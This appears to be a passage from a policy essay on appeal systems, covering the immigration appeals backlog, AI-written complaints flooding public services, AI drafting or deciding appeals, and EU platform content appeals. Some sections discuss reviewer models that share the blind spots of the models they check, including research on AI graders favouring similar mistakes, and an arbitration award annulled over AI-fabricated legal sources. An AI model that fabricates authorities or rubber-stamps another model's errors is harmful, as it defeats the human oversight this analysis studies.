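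The reform reduced the Board's queue by about 23,000 cases, but by 2005 it was contributing to some 10,000 extra petitions a year in courts where three judges normally decide each case. The Board also had to reconsider any case a court sent back, so the shortcut saved less work than the Board's own figures suggested. People who couldn't afford a federal case lost their chance of a careful review.

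In 2012 the department's inspector general found another weakness in those figures. EOIR started counting days at different points for different kinds of appeal. It reported an average of 54 days for appeals decided by one member, when the actual average was 372. To measure how long people wait, an agency has to count from the day they appeal to the day they get an answer.

### A second attempt in 2026

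The Board is much further behind now than it was in 2002. The figures up to 2025 come from EOIR's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Soto.

| Financial year | Pending at year end | Appeals filed | Appeals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34,226 | 30,227 | 33,241 |
| 2019 | 92,244 | 63,234 | 26,271 |
| 2024 | 138,791 | 50,426 | 44,785 |
| 2025 | 202,803 | 99,603 | 35,362 |
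| 2026 | 325,774 | 169,538 | 46,374 |

At its 2026 pace, the Board of Immigration Appeals would need seven years to clear its backlog even if nobody filed another appeal. The backlog has grown by about 187,000 cases in two years, equal to more than a quarter of the reduction that the Executive Office for Immigration Review reports in the immigration courts since January 2025. Part of the backlog has moved from the courts to the Board. Immigration judges ordered deportation or voluntary departure in 83.5% of the cases they completed between October 2025 and August 2026, which gives more people a reason to appeal.

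The department cut the Board from 28 positions to 15 in 2025, arguing that a larger Board had not been more efficient. The Board then completed more appeals in 2026 than in any year for two decades, which gives the department's view some support. But 46,374 appeals among 15 members is nearly 3,100 each, or about 39 minutes per appeal in a 2,000-hour year. Staff lawyers do much of the research and drafting, and temporary members may share the load, but members still have little time to disagree with a draft.

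In February 2026 the department published a rule that would have gone further than Ashcroft's. The Board would have dismissed every appeal unless a majority of its members voted within 10 days to consider it. Most people would also have had 10 days instead of 30 to appeal. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down much of the rule the day before it was to take effect, because the department had not consulted the public first. The ruling concerned procedure, so the department could try again after consulting.

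The department had argued that full review seldom changes anything. By its count, the Board upheld only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits between October 2023 and mid-September 2025. Fourteen former members replied in *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026) that this count probably included only cases coded "sustained". When the Board finds a serious mistake, it often sends the case back to the immigration judge under a different code. The former members found more than 450 successful appeals among published decisions from the first fifteen months of that period.

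Even 450 would be less than 1% of 55,065, so most of the disagreement is about the cases the Board sent back. The former members recall correcting thousands of significant errors over a combined 70 years of service, but they don't have a full count either. A department should at least count every outcome that helps the person who appealed before it decides that an appeal stage is pointless.

### Complaints written by AI

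None of this growth in immigration appeals required AI, but AI can add to a queue by making appeals and complaints easier to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by people's use of AI, that substantially strains a public service. Ordinary chatbots count as agents under this definition.

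The researchers searched for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, courts and freedom of information. A language model with web access suggested 2,288 services to investigate. The researchers included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Language models collected and reviewed the evidence, and the first author checked each recommendation. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

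The number of requests rose in 60% of the 84 cases, their complexity rose in 90%, and both rose in half. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write text and then handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers didn't yet see AI agents navigating government websites on their own. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 and largely attributed the increase to AI. Some of the submissions were more than 4,000 pages long.

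These percentages describe the 84 cases, not public services in general. The researchers searched for surges that somebody had blamed on AI, so they can't say how many services have had no surge. They may also have missed many real surges. Officials notice a long letter full of legal phrases more easily than a short form that a chatbot filled in, which may partly explain why complexity appears so often.

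The study also can't establish how much of any surge AI caused. Suppose an ombuds office's complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, and 600 of the new total are AI-written. AI caused none of the increase if all 600 people would have complained anyway, and all of it if none of them would have. Counting AI-written complaints can't show which is closer to the truth. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures on volume over time, and in some of those, volume started rising before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

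Schmitz and colleagues argue that it would be odd for so many officials in different countries to make the same mistake independently. That is reasonable, but the officials may not be independent, because two years of news about AI-written complaints have made AI an easy explanation for any increase in complaints.

Complaints bodies report much the same pattern, with similar uncertainty:

- The Property Ombudsman in Britain received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, names AI as one cause, along with new housing laws and greater awareness of rights.
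- Complaints to England's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. However, in October 2022 the law removed an eight-week wait before tenants could take a complaint there directly.
- The Irish Data Protection Commission has had a surge of complaints as people use AI to compile them. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports its advice to send "something short and to the point".
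- The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says public bodies are getting more AI-written information requests, and more complex ones, including some that misquote the law. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, adds that requests to central government are at a record high.

The journalist Martin Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise over three years. None of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's part in the rise. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum also cites an American study that found signs of AI text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The study is better evidence of how many people use AI than an official's impression, but it has the same limit as the 600 complaints in the example.

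### Noise, or claims that people never used to make

An official who has to check invented legal references in a 40-page complaint will reasonably see AI as a source of noise. The official may spend a day on a complaint that took the sender a few minutes. Local Government Lawyer points out that public bodies often have a legal duty to consider each submission properly. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that British public bodies are doing this extra work without extra money.

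The other reading is that many of these claims were always valid and people are only now making them. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that governments ration demand by making their processes difficult, often on purpose, and that AI stops this from working. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) makes a similar point and warns against restoring the difficulty without considering whom it excludes. If fewer than one in eight people appeal a refused treatment and most appeals succeed, some of the people who didn't appeal probably had good cases too.

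A surge in complaints written with AI can lower their average quality and still get more people a remedy. Suppose an ombuds office used to get 1,000 complaints a year and upheld 400. With AI, it gets 2,000 and upholds 600. The success rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, so staff will feel, correctly, that complaints have got worse on average. But 200 more people a year get a remedy. One in five of the extra complaints was justified, and whether that is worth the staff time depends on what the remedies are worth and how long the other 800 extra complaints take to handle.

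Success rates in the German social courts could help show which reading is right. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has raised claimants' chances of winning there, but this alone doesn't support the first reading. If the courts have 55% more cases and claimants still win as often as before, then 55% more people are winning, and the new claims are on average as good as the old ones. If the success rate has fallen sharply, the new claims are weaker. The study doesn't report the rate, and courts and ombuds offices should publish theirs. They should also check a sample of decisions, because tired staff may reject good complaints that look machine-written.

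### Ways to handle a surge

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small steps such as guidance on using AI. In a quarter of the cases, they had introduced their own AI tools. The other options differ in how soon an agency can use them and whom they exclude. The times below are rough estimates.

| Response | How soon it can start | Who may lose out |
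|---|---|---|
| Fees | Weeks or months, if the law allows them | People with little money |
| Limits on requests per person | Weeks or months | People with several genuine problems, and advisers who file for many clients |
| Identity checks | Months where digital identity exists, otherwise years | People without documents or internet access |
| Structured forms | Months for one form, years for a whole service | People whose problem doesn't fit the form |
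| More staff | Months or years | Nobody directly, though the money comes from somewhere |
| Grouping similar cases | Weeks, once someone finds the shared fault | People whose cases differ from the rest of the group |

Fees quickly reduce the number of filings, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. But a $50 fee on appeals may well deter a claimant whose income the agency has just cut off, without stopping a company that files $5,000 claims for a commission. Many jurisdictions also ban fees for welfare applications.

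Limits on requests are fairer when one person sends hundreds. Identity checks make those limits enforceable and can let the agency fill in details it already holds. Neither measure would help with 20,000 people who each send one appeal, or with a 4,000-page submission. A page limit would shorten submissions, with exceptions for cases that need more. The ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* offers website text that public bodies can use to ask people to check what AI has written before they send it. This keeps nobody out, but people can ignore it.

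A structured form can make appeals easier to write and to decide. The hypothetical agency could ask each claimant to enter her wages for every month, since those are the figures its model misread. The form would still need a free-text box, because the agency may not yet know everything wrong with the model.

Hiring more staff would help with a lasting increase in appeals but not much with a sudden one. To clear 20,000 extra appeals in a year while keeping up with the usual 90 a week, the panel would have to decide about 475 a week, nearly five times its capacity. By the time the agency had hired and trained that many reviewers, many claimants would have waited a year, and a year later most of the new reviewers would have nothing to do.

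Grouping similar cases works much better for a mass error. The panel could spend two weeks deciding 200 of the appeals in full, at three hours each, to establish what the model got wrong. If reviewers then needed only 20 minutes to check each remaining file for the same fault, they could decide 900 a week and finish the other 19,800 in 22 weeks. This would take less than six months instead of almost four years, though ordinary appeals would have to wait or go to other reviewers. Reviewers would also have to decide individually any files that don't fit the group.

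An agency that treats similar complaints as spam could miss the first sign that a model is at fault. If a model wrongs 20,000 people in the same way and many of them ask the same few chatbots for help with their complaints, the agency will receive thousands of nearly identical letters. A filter for repeated wording would throw them out.

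## Using AI to decide complaints and appeals

A filter that discards letters with repeated wording could instead group them and send them to one reviewer. That would be a modest use of AI, because a person would still decide every appeal. AI can also check a decision that a person has written, draft one for a person to approve, or decide the appeal itself. The more of the decision an agency hands over to AI, the more a fault in the software affects who gets a remedy.

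### Sorting appeals

In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe how the US Social Security Administration's appeals office used software to group similar pending disability cases into small batches. The same staff decided the cases, but after looking up the policy on an issue, they could apply it to the next few. The project ran for a limited time and seemed to reduce processing time and rework.

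The office also built a model that estimated each pending claim's chance of success. Staff generally moved the claims with the highest estimates up the queue, without showing the estimates to the people deciding them. The model predicted that 10% of cases would succeed, when the usual rate was 2.5% to 3%. In a queue of 10,000, it would predict 1,000 awards when at most about 300 claims would succeed. An agency that paid everyone on the list would make at least 700 mistaken payments, while one that used the list only to set the order would hear those weak cases early. But people at the bottom of the list wait longer, and if the model underestimates claims involving irregular wages, people with such wages will tend to be there each time.

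### Checking drafts for errors

The SSA's Insight software checks disability decisions after a person has written them. It extracts the findings and reasoning from the text, looks up agency data such as the claimant's date of birth, and searches for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, if a draft cites a regulation for older workers but the claimant is too young for it, Insight alerts the writer. Insight doesn't propose an outcome, and the writer can ignore its alerts. Appeals staff also run it on decisions that judges have already issued.

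This works partly because disability decisions follow a fixed five-step sequence, so the software can look for each finding in its expected place. An agency that writes its decisions as free-form letters would find Insight harder to copy.

The best figures on Insight are old and come from an internal study of about 50,000 cases, described in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software* (2019) by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Supervisors sent back 12.6% of the cases in which analysts had used Insight, compared with 21.5% of the others. Analysts who used Insight also recorded more errors per case (0.9 against 0.7) and finished 4.7 days sooner. However, analysts chose whether to use the software, and the more careful or enthusiastic ones may have chosen it more often. The inspector general couldn't determine whether Insight had improved draft hearing decisions or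 reduced the number that the appeals office sent back, because the agency had kept too little data.

Another internal study found that two of the alerts had a precision above 86%, meaning fewer than 14 in every 100 were false alarms, but this doesn't measure how many errors the software missed. Insight also works mainly from the decision's text, so a clear, well-organised decision that misreads the medical evidence could pass. In 2019 the hearing offices required writers to use it only for decisions fully in the claimant's favour, which does little for people the agency wrongly refuses.

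The Social Security Administration (2024) still listed Insight in its inventory of AI tools. Department of Veterans Affairs officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also reports that a congresswoman said some staff were getting incorrect information from the department's claims technology.

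### Drafting the decision

In arbitration, two sides have a private decision-maker, rather than a court, settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, opened its AI arbitrator to users in November 2025. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool handles two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony.

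The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process in which each side submits its arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. After the parties correct the summaries, the AI analyses the main issues, a human arbitrator comments on that analysis, and the AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final version. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

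Letting people correct the summary is a good idea for benefits appeals too. A claimant could notice at once that the software had recorded one good month's wages as her regular income. She is the person most likely to catch that mistake, and she needs no legal knowledge to do so.

The association advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of at least 35%, figures that Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* attributes to early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives another association estimate, a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be 40–50% faster. The tool had not produced any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it, so none of these figures measured its performance in live disputes.

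The parties can give that agreement before any dispute exists. The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases, where a company could put consent into its standard terms. A customer who ticked a box two years earlier has agreed in a much weaker sense than a builder whose lawyer negotiated the contract.

A Québec case shows the risk of a person signing a decision that AI helped to write. On 22 April 2026, the province's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because he had relied on legal sources that didn't exist. Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, explain that in the court's view he had delegated part of his power to decide. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*. The annulment was apparently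 the first time a state court had set aside an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. An AI draft that cites real cases but misunderstands the evidence would be much harder to challenge than one with fake citations, which are easy to find by looking them up.

### Letting AI decide

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt, handles small disputes online and without lawyers, but it hardly uses AI. The Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*, current to February 2026, reports that the tribunal uses AI only in its Solution Explorer, a questionnaire that guides people to legal information. Staff wrote all of that information, and the AI, which is basic and non-generative, only helps users move between questions.

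The tribunal decided against generative AI for legal work after demonstrations in which tightly controlled systems gave wrong answers from correct source material. Staff would have to check everything, and the tribunal thought this would take more work than the AI saved. The reasoning is sound, because a draft saves time only if checking it takes less work than writing it. However, the tribunal has not published error rates, and newer models may change the calculation.

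Other Canadian bodies also reserve decisions for humans. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Practice Direction* states that members don't use AI to write decisions or analyse evidence, and the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's practice note entitles parties to a decision by a human. Québec's Superior Court began testing chatbots for judges in autumn 2025, but the chatbots refuse requests to write a decision.

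Governments have been less cautious about first decisions. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the law professor Frank Pasquale cites MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for finding unemployment benefit fraud. It charged more than 40,000 people, and 93% of the charges turned out to be wrong. MIDAS was much simpler than a language model, so its error rate can't be used to estimate a language model's, but it does show that an automated system can wrongly charge tens of thousands of people before anyone stops it.

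### Experiments comparing models with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had used in an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done, and *Judge AI* reports the same pattern in other leading models. The results for the judges are imprecise because only about eight judges saw each version.

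Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), using a car-accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The experiment varied which law applied, whether that law was a firm rule or a flexible standard, and which side deserved sympathy. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so there is little reason to doubt that AI can apply a clear rule to agreed facts.

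But a flexible standard leaves room for judgement, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate disagreements. Benefits rules often contain such standards, for example by letting officials waive a debt because of hardship. Comparisons of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals found that the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law. That is desirable when the law makes a claimant's circumstances irrelevant, but not when it tells officials to consider them.

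The experiments also supplied the facts, but in many benefits appeals the facts are in dispute. The invented agency's model, for example, errs by misreading wages, not by misunderstanding the law.

AI did worse in a study where the task was prediction. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised trial of a risk score in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing a judge the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with an older language model would have made them worse.

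### The case for AI deciding small appeals

The argument for letting AI decide low-value appeals is that many people would otherwise get no hearing, that a model treats similar cases alike, and that anyone who loses can still appeal to a human.

Some British claimants wait eight months for a tribunal, and a same-day AI decision could save someone's tenancy. But most people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and a faster appeal doesn't help someone who doesn't know she has a case. AI would help more if the agency also used it to check decisions that nobody had appealed, since nobody reviews those now. Agencies also choose how many human reviewers to employ. If an agency cuts its appeals staff and then offers AI because hearings take too long, it has caused the delay it uses to justify the AI.

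The evidence on consistency is mixed. In the comparisons with laypeople and legal professionals, the models' decisions varied far less than the humans' did. Yet Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an experiment in which telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer to a question about tomatoes. It also warns that a commercial model may answer the same question differently a few months later. An agency can test for the first problem by submitting the same appeal in several wordings. It can reduce the second by using one version of the model for all appeals that arise from the same fault, though neither step makes the answers correct.

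Human review at the next stage offers limited protection, because most people don't get that far. Suppose AI wrongly rejects 200 appeals. If 35% of those people continue, the rate at which British PIP claimants go from reconsideration to appeal, 70 reach a human. If 4% continue, the rate for outside review of HealthCare.gov denials, eight do.

An agency could avoid this by letting AI grant appeals but not refuse them, and automatically sending every other case to a person. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 5,000 appeals came from people the agency had wronged and 4,000 from people it hadn't. Human reviewers who grant 60% of the first group and 10% of the second restore 600 awards correctly and 400 by mistake. If an equally accurate AI goes first and makes independent mistakes, the two stages together restore 840 correctly and 760 by mistake. The change is worthwhile if leaving someone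 without income is sufficiently worse than overpaying someone else, which may well be the case for subsistence benefits. The 1,000 people whose appeals the AI grants also get an answer immediately.

This design also answers much of Pasquale's objection. He argues that due process in all but trivial or routine cases requires a chance to explain oneself, a human decision-maker, reasons and an appeal. He draws on role-reversibility, the idea that whoever judges should also be open to being judged in the same way. A model can't lose its home, so on this view its judgment lacks something even if it is accurate. That is a serious reason not to let a model refuse a claim, but it is hard to see why a human would be needed to grant one.

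The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner would "want a human to flip the coin" in cases that could go either way. He doubts AI will displace judges and expects judges to rely on it quietly.

### A reviewer with the same blind spot

The figure of 840 is based on the assumption that the AI and the human reviewers make independent mistakes. That assumption could be badly wrong if the agency reviews its model's decisions with a similar model. Suppose the agency uses such a model to check the 25,000 stopped awards of people with irregular wages, 20,000 of which were wrongly stopped.

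| | Independent reviewer model | Reviewer model with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions upheld | 2,000 of 20,000 | 18,000 of 20,000 |
| Right decisions upheld | 4,500 of 5,000 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Share of upheld decisions that are wrong | 31% | 80% |

Before the review, 80% of these decisions were wrong. How much a reviewer's agreement reduces that chance depends on how much more often the reviewer upholds right decisions than wrong ones. The independent model upholds right decisions nine times as often (90% against 10%), so when it upholds a decision, the chance that the decision is wrong falls to 31%. The model with the same fault upholds both equally often, so the chance stays at 80%.

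Real models probably fall somewhere between these two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve. Neither paper tested benefits appeals, but an agency would need good evidence before assuming that its pair of models is an exception.

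### A reviewer who defers

A human reviewer has different blind spots from a model and so can catch some errors the model misses, but may catch few of them after seeing the model's answer. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 appeal decisions and gets 200 wrong. If reviewers catch a quarter of the errors, 150 people still get a wrong decision that an official has signed.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty software seem safe to use. He wanted agencies to show that a particular kind of oversight works before relying on it, and to submit their evidence to public review.

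Later experiments support him in part. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They report that participants followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. But in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm more than they followed a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants.

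These results are compatible, because people may trust software no more than they trust a colleague and still trust both too much. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, attorneys who checked draft decisions written by people missed most of what the court later objected to. If reviewers trust drafts too much whoever or whatever wrote them, a warning that a draft came from AI won't help much, and the agency should change what reviewers see and when they see it.

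### Safeguards

Using a reviewer model from a different company is the easiest safeguard, and it should reduce the faults the two models share without removing them. To measure what remains, the agency can take a few hundred decisions that people have carefully established to be wrong, mix them with correct ones, and count how many of each the reviewer model upholds. If it upholds most of the wrong ones, it offers little protection, even though it comes from a different company.

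That test covers only errors the agency already knows about. To find others, people need to re-decide a random sample of appeals without seeing either model's answer. If they re-decide 400 of the appeals that the AI would reject and disagree with the AI on 10% of them, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 7% and 13%. At three hours each, this takes 1,200 hours. The agency should sample people with unusual circumstances more heavily, since a fault that affects 1% of cases would appear only about four times in 400. As with the reopened files, two people should decide some of the cases separately.

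Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the AI's draft. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice, although people least liked the designs that worked best. Recording a view first would also take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Reviewers need to be able to reject a draft without being penalized. If approving one takes ten minutes, replacing it takes three hours, and managers count only finished cases, reviewers will approve nearly everything. The agency could give reviewers credit for the time a replacement takes and keep every AI draft so that an auditor or court can compare it with the final decision. If the blind sample suggests that 10% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who has handled 300 should have changed about 30, and one who has changed none probably isn't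 reviewing them.

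## Complaints to online platforms and independent appeal bodies

Online platforms run the largest working system of appeals against automated decisions. In the second half of 2025, the biggest platforms in the European Union decided 45.3 million user complaints, or nearly 250,000 a day, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's tally of the companies' own reports. The complaints concerned things like posts, accounts and product listings, so the stakes were usually lower than in a benefits appeal, though someone who sells through Instagram can lose her income if she loses her account.

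The rules come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied to the largest platforms since 2023.

### From a removed photograph to a court

In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the picture to comply with the nudity rules of Meta, Facebook's owner.

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons that gives the rule and the facts the platform relied on, discloses any use of automation and explains how to challenge the decision. Platforms have sent billions of these statements, without personal data, to a public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that every published statement records whether the decision was automated, but this entry isn't always reliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and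 Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but recorded none in the database.

Automated systems make about half of all moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. The share is much higher at TikTok, where Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that software dealt with 93.8% of violating content before any human saw it, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. With 112 million removals, those rates imply about 2.5 million mistakes. In the second half of 2025, TikTok also reversed about 7.1 million decisions after users complained. Users can also complain about other decisions, such as account suspensions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 97.6% is not the accuracy rate for everything TikTok decides.

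The next step is an internal complaint under Article 20. It is free, users have at least six months to make it, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. Companies of this size can afford to have a person review every complaint. At two minutes each, reviewing the 45.3 million complaints would take 1.5 million hours, or about 1,500 people working full time for half a year.

Platforms reversed all or part of their decisions in 39.1% of these complaints. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports an earlier reversal rate of 30%, from 165 million appeals over two years. Rates range from 46.2% at TikTok to 9.6% at YouTube. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker complaints or is less willing to reverse its decisions, but the rates can't show which.

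YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly making "manifestly unfounded" complaints, more than one for every five complaints it decided. The DSA allows this, and it is one way to handle a large volume of complaints. But it lets the company judge who is abusing the right to challenge its own decisions.

A user can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21, whether or not she has complained to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies, and the user picks one that handles her type of dispute. The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, which found that the picture complied with Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

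Very few users take their disputes to outside bodies. They sent 14,989 in the second half of 2025, while the platforms rejected about 27.6 million internal complaints, a ratio of between five and six outside disputes for every 10,000 rejections. Many users probably don't know the option exists. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a paper by the certified bodies, describes a platform that puts the option behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU".

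The photographer could also have sued. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after X limited the visibility of his account without properly explaining why. Court rulings bind the platform, but few people will sue over one photograph.

### Winning because the platform didn't answer

By Maynard's count, outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in that half-year and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. Much of that rate may have little to do with the quality of moderation.

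Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows why. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 were:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| For the user, after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| For the platform, after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| For the user by default | 7,378 |

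Users won 88% of all these decisions, but only 59% of those in which a reviewer saw the content. Neither figure is the platforms' error rate.

The problem is worst for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Across all platforms, when the centre could review a suspension, it agreed with the platform about 65% of the time. Many of the people who won by default might therefore have lost a proper review, and others had a good case that nobody examined.

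Platforms give several reasons for not cooperating. The DSA lets users challenge decisions about information they provided, and platforms often reply that they acted on the user's behaviour instead. That is sometimes right, such as when someone logs in from a blocked device. But the ODS Network says that platforms also use this argument when the "behaviour" was posting content, and that the argument has excluded thousands of cases. Platforms also cite privacy. YouTube said in 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the safeguards needed to receive user data (The Sun (Malaysia), *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, 2025). The two have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has begun sending content.

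Some platforms also argue that a dispute ends when the restriction does. In one of the Network's examples, a platform took down a user's post about a candidate five days before an election. It put the post back two days after the vote, then refused to take part in the dispute because there was nothing left to restore. The user had already lost the chance to reach voters in the last days before the election, and a finding that the removal was wrong could still have cleared any penalty on the account.

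Platforms must engage in good faith, but the result is only a recommendation, so a user who wins may still get nothing. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin where two of them work. Complainants ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and under 7% against Meta's platforms. The difference between TikTok and Meta is too large to be explained by the design of the law alone.

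Regulators have started to respond. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission procured, concluded in November 2026 that the system works but needs clearer rules and better cooperation. Later that month, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. But Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) points out that the problem of wrongful account suspensions remains unsolved.

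### Four tests of independence

A reviewer is independent if the organisation under review can't control who decides, put financial pressure on them, withhold awkward cases or ignore the decision. Each of the three channels fails at least one of these four tests.

| | Platform's own review | Meta's Oversight Board | Certified EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The platform | Trustees, with the Board helping to select new members | The body, under a regulator's certificate |
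| Who pays? | The platform | Meta, through a trust | The platform, for each case |
| Who chooses the cases? | Users | The Board | Users |
| Does the result bind? | Yes, in practice | Yes for the post, no for policy advice | No |

A platform's own review is the least independent kind of review, but it corrects by far the most decisions. Platforms reversed 17.7 million of their own decisions in half a year, while outside bodies ruled against them 6,641 times. An internal reviewer can see the content and restore it immediately.

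Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review difficult decisions on its platforms. It chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it still decides whether to add more. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and decides a few dozen, so it is very unlikely to decide an ordinary user's appeal, and its main value lies in changing Meta's policies. For example, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board's advice on Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, will guide how Meta introduces them in more countries.

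The certified bodies do better on access, because any eligible user can bring a case. A certificate lasts at most five years before it needs extending, as the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* explains, so regulators can periodically reconsider a poor certification. The bodies' financial links to the platforms are more of a concern. Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. However, it has since ruled against Meta often enough that it would be hard to accuse it of favouring the company in return.

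The four tests don't cover access to evidence. An appeal body could pass all of them and still be unable to decide an appeal if the platform won't show it the post.

### The fee rule, and the charge that it favours users

Platforms pay the certified bodies' fees even when they win the dispute. Under the DSA, the bodies can charge users only a nominal fee, and at present none of them charges one.

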